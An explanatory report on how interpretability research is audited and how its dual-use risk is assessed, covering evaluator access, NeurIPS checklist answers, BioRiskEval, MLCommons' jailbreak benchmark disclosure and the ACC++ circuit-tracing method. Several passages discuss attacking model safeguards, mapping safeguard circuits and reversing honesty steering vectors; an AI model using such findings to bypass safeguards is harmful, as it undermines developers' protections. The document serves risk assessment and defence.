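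**On-site work.** Evaluators can instead use the company's computers on its premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Charnock and colleagues list controls from other industries, such as escorts, staff screening, activity logs and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators could then inspect complete hidden states without taking any away. But an evaluator who works with several AI companies could remember one company's methods and unintentionally pass them on to another. On-site work also takes company staff time, and other researchers can't easily repeat it.

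According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would check safety practices and report incidents, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. How independent they are will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

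A secure enclave is a part of a computer protected by confidential computing, the memory encryption described earlier. The company could put its weights inside, the evaluator could add a probe and test questions, and both could agree in advance on what comes out. This protects both the weights and the questions, which the company could otherwise train its model to answer well. An enclave can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, which reduces the need to trust the host, although both sides still have to trust the maker of the processor.

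Encryption does not protect results that both sides have agreed to release. An enclave that returned unlimited hidden states would leak as much as an ordinary server. Charnock and colleagues also report that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools in general must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models. Until then, a company could use hosted probes that return only scores for most tests, and on-site work for the few that need complete hidden states.

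## How is the dual-use risk of an interpretability paper assessed?

The researchers who write an interpretability paper usually assess its dual-use risk themselves, often in a sentence or two. Dual-use risk is the risk that people will use a helpful finding to do harm. One major conference asks authors about safeguards, but only for the data and models they release, so researchers whose paper only describes a new method can answer that the question does not apply. Some organisations go much further and let other people influence what they publish.

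### Two different worries

An interpretability paper could help an attacker, for example by showing how to recover someone's text from stolen hidden states. It could also help developers build more capable models before anyone knows how to make those models safe.

These worries call for different assessments. Researchers can judge how much a finding helps attackers by comparing it with what attackers could already do, as in the marginal-risk framework. To judge its effect on capabilities, they have to consider ordinary AI developers, who can legitimately use a paper to build a better model. The worry is that the field will learn to make models more capable faster than it learns to make them safe. Warning the affected company before publishing, the usual remedy for a security flaw, doesn't help with this because there is no flaw to fix.

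### Does understanding a model help people build a stronger one?

An interpretability result could help a developer remove an inefficiency or come up with a new design. Better tools could also speed up the routine work of training a model, finding out what went wrong and trying again.

In 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, proposed using this risk to decide how widely to share a result. If a result could greatly improve models, its authors would first show it to a few people they trust. They could later share it on a specialist forum, then in a public preprint, and finally at a conference, where the audience is largest but few readers work on safety. Low-risk results could go straight to the public.

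Under this proposal, general insights into how neural networks work need the most care, since they could lead to new designs or training methods. Probing carries less risk, because a detector for some property of a text rarely suggests how to build a better model. Finding another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk.

The proposal was not opposed to publishing, which lets other people check a result and build on it, helps newcomers join a small field, and makes authors more careful. But nobody can reliably withdraw a published idea. A few results probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so a researcher whose first five papers caused no harm has learned little about the risk of the sixth.

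Some researchers found this too cautious and would publish almost all interpretability work. They worried that secrecy would discourage people from entering the field. Several thought researchers should consider the risk before starting a project, and usually choose a different one if they expect the result to be too dangerous to share. One doubted that "interpretability" was a useful category for assessing risk, because other basic AI research raises the same worry and different kinds of interpretability work carry very different risks. The same researcher pointed out that many techniques that make a model easier to understand also make it perform worse, and saw this as a reason to publish them.

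Others thought the danger was still to come. They believed interpretability had done little to improve models only because it explained so little about them. Someone who understood a model well enough to write an equivalent program by hand could probably improve it too. If so, the lack of harm so far is weak evidence that the field will stay harmless, and researchers should set up ways to share sensitive results among trusted groups before they need them.

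Both sides pointed out that far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe. Those wary of publishing concluded that any new insight would mostly serve capabilities. Their opponents replied that one more paper adds little to capabilities research, which is already enormous, but a lot to safety research, which is small. They also argued that software tools improve when thousands of people use them and report problems, which requires making them public. The case for publishing seems stronger for tools and routine findings, while the case for caution is more convincing for a rare discovery that nobody else was about to make.

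The best-known test case is a pair of model designs, H3 (2022) and Hyena (2023), whose developers cited Anthropic's research on induction heads as an inspiration. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) explains that an induction head, a type of attention component, helps a model continue a repeated pattern. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Ms Dupont", the model can use this to predict "Dupont" after the next "Ms". H3's developers used simple tasks based on this skill to find out what earlier alternatives to attention could not do.

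H3 was meant to process long texts with less compute. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows with n², where n is the number of tokens, while H3's grows with n log n. For 8,192 tokens, n² is about 67 million and n log₂ n is about 106,000. The real saving is much smaller, because the two kinds of step take different amounts of compute and a model has other parts, but it grows with the length of the text.

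Through H3, an interpretability finding had a small and indirect part in Evo 2, a genome model whose misuse other researchers now study. Evo 2 uses a later design from the same family as H3, and Wei and colleagues, who tested the model, took some of its hidden states from what they call a "Hyena Block". The size of the finding's contribution is unclear, since H3's developers might have thought of similar tests anyway. Most of the mathematics behind H3 came from a separate line of research, and most leading language models still use attention. Some people therefore concluded, slightly too strongly, that interpretability had contributed nothing lasting to capabilities.

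The more recent *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent improvement in the predictions of Llama 3.2 1B when a hidden state was replaced with a copy made by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, which researchers hope will correspond to recognisable ideas. The copy is imperfect, so using it normally makes predictions slightly worse. With 64 dictionary entries per token, however, the model's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, fell by 0.20, which corresponds to multiplying the typical probability by about 1.22. A standard sparse autoencoder raised the error by 0.10.

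However, the method used the correct next token to choose which layer to copy at each position, and a model writing new text doesn't have that token. The experiment may reveal something about where predictions form, but it does not show that anyone could use the tool to build a better chatbot.

### What NeurIPS asks authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to fill in a checklist. Under "Safeguards", they must state whether the paper describes measures for "responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. Suitable measures include usage rules, restricted access and safety filters. Authors can answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A", and "N/A" means the paper poses no such risks.

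The table summarises the answers in four interpretability preprints from 2025 and 2026 to "Safeguards" and to a second item, "Broader impacts", which asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. Trott studied how far findings about one model apply to others, and Zeng and colleagues introduced a new kind of sparse autoencoder. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proposed another kind, which can represent an idea such as the months of the year with several directions instead of one. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced how parts of a model pass information to each other.

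| Paper | Safeguards | Broader impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Trott | No. He created no new text collections or language models, and the results are unlikely candidates for misuse. | No. He discusses effects on research but not, at length, on society. |
| Dalili and Mahdavi | N/A. Their model is not at high risk of misuse. | N/A. They don't think the work has a broader impact on society. |
| Franco and colleagues | N/A. The paper is about interpretability and poses no such risks. | Yes. The method could help with audits, but people could also use such findings to alter a model's safeguards. |
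| Zeng and colleagues | N/A. They release only research code, not high-risk models or scraped data. | Yes. The method supports audits, and they foresee no direct harm. |

Four papers are too few to represent the field, but they show a gap in the Safeguards item, which covers only what authors release. Someone who invented a much better way to reconstruct private prompts from hidden states could also answer "N/A" if they released no risky model or dataset, even though readers could learn the method from the paper.

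The answers in the table are mostly reasonable replies to the question as written, but Franco and colleagues claim more than they need to in their explanation. They could have written that they released no high-risk model, but they wrote that interpretability work doesn't pose such risks, although an appendix to their paper names one.

Broader impacts partly fills the gap, because it applies to the whole work, including its methods. Under the guidelines, authors should consider harm from misuse, from a technology working as intended, and from wrong results. The guidelines mention privacy and surveillance, and suggest remedies such as controlled release or publishing a defence alongside an attack.

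Under the guidelines, authors should point out "a direct path to any negative applications", but not every theoretical paper has to discuss remote dangers. A better image generator has a direct path because people could use it to make deepfakes, but a general algorithm for training neural networks does not, even though somebody could use it to train a deepfake generator faster. By this standard, a prompt-inversion method clearly needs a discussion of privacy. A sparse autoencoder is closer to the general algorithm, so Dalili and Mahdavi's "N/A" is defensible. But authors who answer "N/A" are also supposed to explain why, and Dalili and Mahdavi only restate their answer.

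Neither item covers who the attacker is or what that attacker can already do. Zeng and colleagues came closest to addressing this. They expect no direct harm because their method works on models that are already public and enables no new harmful uses. The first reason is a fact about their experiments, but the second is a judgement, which is plausible for the small Llama model they studied. Their code is public, however, so other people can adapt it to models and hidden states that are not public.

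### BioRiskEval's ethics statement

In their short ethics statement for BioRiskEval, an evaluation of Evo 2, Wei and colleagues argue that the model's performance is too modest to pose a real-world threat, that the study used only public data and code, that the work should encourage better safeguards, and that its benefits outweigh the possible misuse.

Wei and colleagues' data support the first half of the first claim, since the correlations between predictions and laboratory results were modest, even after fine-tuning or probing. Their conclusion that the model's abilities are "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes" is a judgement, because they did not measure whether the predictions would help a person accomplish anything. They also list several potentially harmful abilities that BioRiskEval does not cover.

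The paper's emphasis also changes between sections. Wei and colleagues describe fine-tuning and probing as "practical for adversaries" in the discussion, where they argue for stronger safeguards. In the ethics statement, they stress how limited the results are. Both can be true, because a method can be easy to use and still achieve little. But someone who reads only one of these passages will get a misleading impression of the risk.

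Readers can check the claim about public data and code against the sources that the paper lists. Wei and colleagues infer from it that their study "does not expand the threat landscape", but this inference is less well supported, because collecting and preparing public data takes work. They combined 16 sets of mutation measurements, converted them to a format that Evo 2 can read, and removed duplicates from a repository to leave 10.2 million sequences. They also published their own evaluation framework and new findings about how much fine-tuning and probing achieve.

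The study still probably adds very little to the threat. Almost anyone able to run Evo 2 would already know about linear probes, and one with modest accuracy would not help an attacker much. This argument is better than the one about public data because it concerns what an attacker would gain. It would be stronger with an estimate of how many hours the prepared data and code would save a competent person.

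The last two claims are about benefits. The experiments identify a specific weakness in data filtering, which developers who rely on it can learn from. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks is a judgement, since Wei and colleagues measured neither. Three of them work at SecureBio and two at the Center for AI Safety, which both study dangers of this kind, so their judgement is informed. But the statement doesn't mention any review by someone outside the project.

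### What a fuller assessment includes

Many interpretability methods work equally well for good and bad purposes. Weight editing can correct a factual error in a model or insert one, and a steering vector that makes a model more honest can make it less honest when subtracted from its activations. Details of how a model's safeguards work internally can also help someone bypass them.

Interpretability researchers who have written about dual-use risk generally recommend withholding the details of safety-critical mechanisms when the danger is clear, rather than making the whole field secretive. They also recommend giving developers a chance to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. They advise developers to combine several unrelated safeguards and test them against someone who knows exactly how they work, which makes developers less dependent on what researchers choose to publish.

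An interpretability paper can also do harm without an attacker. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no sign of deception and reports that the model isn't deceptive. A developer who believes the report might release a dangerous model. The team should instead state which part it examined and what its tools could have missed. The NeurIPS guidelines cover this harm because they include harm from technology that gives incorrect results, but assessors who consider only attackers would overlook it.

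The most detailed published account of a disclosure decision comes from outside interpretability. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested how well the safeguards of eight open-weight models hold up under deliberate attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, explain how they decided what to publish. They treated each decision as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm instead of the most typical one. For every category of harm, they asked:

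- How severe and widespread could the harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
- Does the content have any lawful use?
- Do attackers mainly lack information, or do they lack materials and equipment?
- How skilled are the people likely to act on it?

They also recommend considering whether a weakness affects many systems, whether attackers could exploit it on a large scale and whether developers can fix it. In their view, a result that only documents a weakness is less risky than one that saves an attacker effort, expertise or resources.

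Asking whether an attacker lacks information or materials is especially useful for interpretability papers. A better probe doesn't much help an attacker who knows what to do but lacks a laboratory, though even a partial answer could matter if information is the main obstacle. Focusing on the worst realistic harm guards against wishful thinking, but it is harder to apply. A pessimist can imagine a disaster for almost any paper, so the assessment depends heavily on what counts as realistic.

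MLCommons published overall grades for each model, results for each type of harm averaged across models, its scoring rules and the measured error rate of its automated judge. It withheld the attack prompts, the code that produced them and the judge's exact settings. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the prompts private. Attackers could use them, and developers could train their models to pass those particular tests without making the models safer. Only the first reason concerns dual-use risk, and an interpretability paper should also separate that risk from other reasons for withholding material.

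The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written broader guidance on risks from AI models across their life cycle, which researchers would have to adapt to a paper about someone else's model. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or NIST AI 800-1, in January 2025. NIST says that the guidelines are voluntary and that the second draft takes account of comments from more than 70 experts. Public comment on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists NIST as processing the comments from that date. It is unclear whether NIST has since issued a final version, so authors who use the document should cite it as a draft.

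### Six questions for a paper

The marginal-risk framework and the MLCommons criteria together suggest six questions that authors of an interpretability paper could answer in about a page:

1. What could an attacker steal, reveal or damage with the help of this paper?
2. What access would they need, and what can they already do with it?
3. How much money, time or skill would the paper save them?
4. Do the method and the findings work on other models?
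5. Can anyone fix the problem, and have they had time to do so?
6. How does the paper help people who defend or audit models?

Besides asking about attackers, authors can ask whether a developer could use the result to make a model more capable without learning anything that makes it safer.

Franco and colleagues' paper is a good test, because its authors gave a risk in one place and "N/A" in another. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part of a layer, pays attention to a particular earlier token. The head calculates a score for each earlier token:

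score = x·Ω·y

Here x is the hidden state of the current token, y is the hidden state of the earlier token, and Ω is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. Softmax then turns the scores into shares of attention. Since a hidden state is a running sum, ACC++ can calculate how the attention would change if any one term were removed.

Suppose Ω multiplies the first number in x by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The current token's hidden state is (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) from one earlier component and (0, 1) from another. Two earlier tokens, A and B, have hidden states (1, 1) and (0, 1).

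| Current token's hidden state | Score for A | Score for B | Attention to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, (1, 1) | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Without (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Without (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 95% |

Both components raise A's score, but only the first explains why the head attends more to A than to B, because the second helps B equally. ACC++ looks for contributions like the first. It splits each component's addition into separate directions, ranks the pieces by their effect on the attention, and removes them one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. It then does the same for the components that produced those pieces. The result is a map of the connections that mattered for one prompt, which researchers call a circuit. For one task in Gemma 2 2B, the maps had 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method.

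The paper exposes no private text or secret company weights, because the prompts were simple test sentences and the models were already public. The remaining target, which Franco and colleagues name themselves, is the parts of a model that implement its safeguards. They studied tasks such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and did not trace the safeguards.

ACC++ needs both the hidden states and the weights, because Ω comes from the weights. A chatbot customer therefore can't use it, and neither can someone who has stolen only hidden states. Anyone who can use it on an open model can also fine-tune that model, which is a more direct way to change its behaviour.

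The paper would save such a person little or no work. Tracing one prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on the smaller models and about a minute on Gemma 2 2B with one high-end graphics processor, so tracing 3,000 prompts on Gemma would take about 50 hours. The attacker would then have a set of maps but still have to work out what to change. A map might help a patient attacker make a smaller and less noticeable change than fine-tuning would, but Franco and colleagues did not test this.

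The method should work on many transformers, since Franco and colleagues adapted it to common variations in how models calculate attention, but the maps it produces don't transfer well. In GPT-2 Small, the maps depended heavily on the order of the names in the sentence, while in Pythia-160M, a small research model, they varied with minor changes in wording. In a multilingual model, the same components appeared in each language but often passed different signals.

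Trott's results also suggest that knowing where a component is in one model is little help in finding it in another. He studied attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, in four sizes of Pythia model with nine random starting points each. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions varied much more, even between models of the same design trained on the same data. An attacker therefore learns little about other models from a paper that identifies an important head by its number, though findings about the head's function may carry over better.

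The paper reports no flaw in a product, so companies have nothing to fix. It has a real but still limited benefit for defenders. An auditor could use a map to investigate why a model gave a strange answer to one prompt. Franco and colleagues had a language model write short descriptions of the signals, then tested whether each description picked out the right examples better than chance. The share that passed was 63% in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. An auditor would need better results on much larger models before relying on such descriptions.

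The effect on capabilities also looks small. A developer might use the maps to debug a model, but the paper proposes no new design or training method, and any improvement from debugging would come with some understanding of the model.

Publishing the paper and its code in full was therefore reasonable. The assessment would change if someone applied ACC++ to the safeguards of a widely used model and published the resulting map. The attacker would have the same access, but the target would be more important and the paper might save the attacker substantial work. The developer should therefore be told before publication. Authors should also state that ACC++ only reads the model, while some of the experiments used to check its results changed hidden states during a run.

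### Who checks the answers?

For most papers, the authors assess the risk and reviewers may question their assessment. NeurIPS reviewers see the checklist and can refer a submission to separate ethics reviewers. But reviewers usually know only what the authors tell them, and a sentence such as "our model is not high risk" gives them little to check. A preprint may get no outside check before it is posted, and anyone may have downloaded the code by the time reviewers see the paper.

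A company whose product has a flaw can check more than outsiders can, because it knows its own system. OpenAI, for example, confirmed Carlini and colleagues' measurements. But a company also has an interest in keeping embarrassing results quiet, so it should not be the only judge of what is published.

MLCommons consulted more widely, sending preliminary results and its disclosure plan to working-group members and outside experts before publication. Child-safety specialists in Europe and North America reviewed the disclosure plan for results on child sexual exploitation, and one member organisation reviewed the attack code. Authorised researchers can inspect the evidence later, although Maple and colleagues report only the member organisation's review so far.

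This consultation changed what MLCommons published. A member organisation suggested that results for a single model on a single type of harm should appear only with margins of error. MLCommons agreed but couldn't meet this condition, because its automated judge still made too many mistakes and it had only 24 basic prompts for each type of harm. It therefore withheld those results for all eight models. But the child-safety specialists advised that results for individual models would be valuable to organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, and MLCommons now expects to publish them in future versions.

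Both examples come from MLCommons's own account, and one organisation's experience can't show how often reviews change decisions. But they show that a review can lead to more openness as well as less, and that concerns about accuracy can justify waiting as much as concerns about danger.

The four interpretability checklists contain no comparable evidence. All four teams made their code available, and none describes a result withheld or changed because of the risk. They may have had nothing to withhold. A checklist completed for a finished paper also can't show which experiments the authors decided not to run. Authors could make their assessments easier to judge by naming who reviewed them and recording what changed as a result, even if nothing did.
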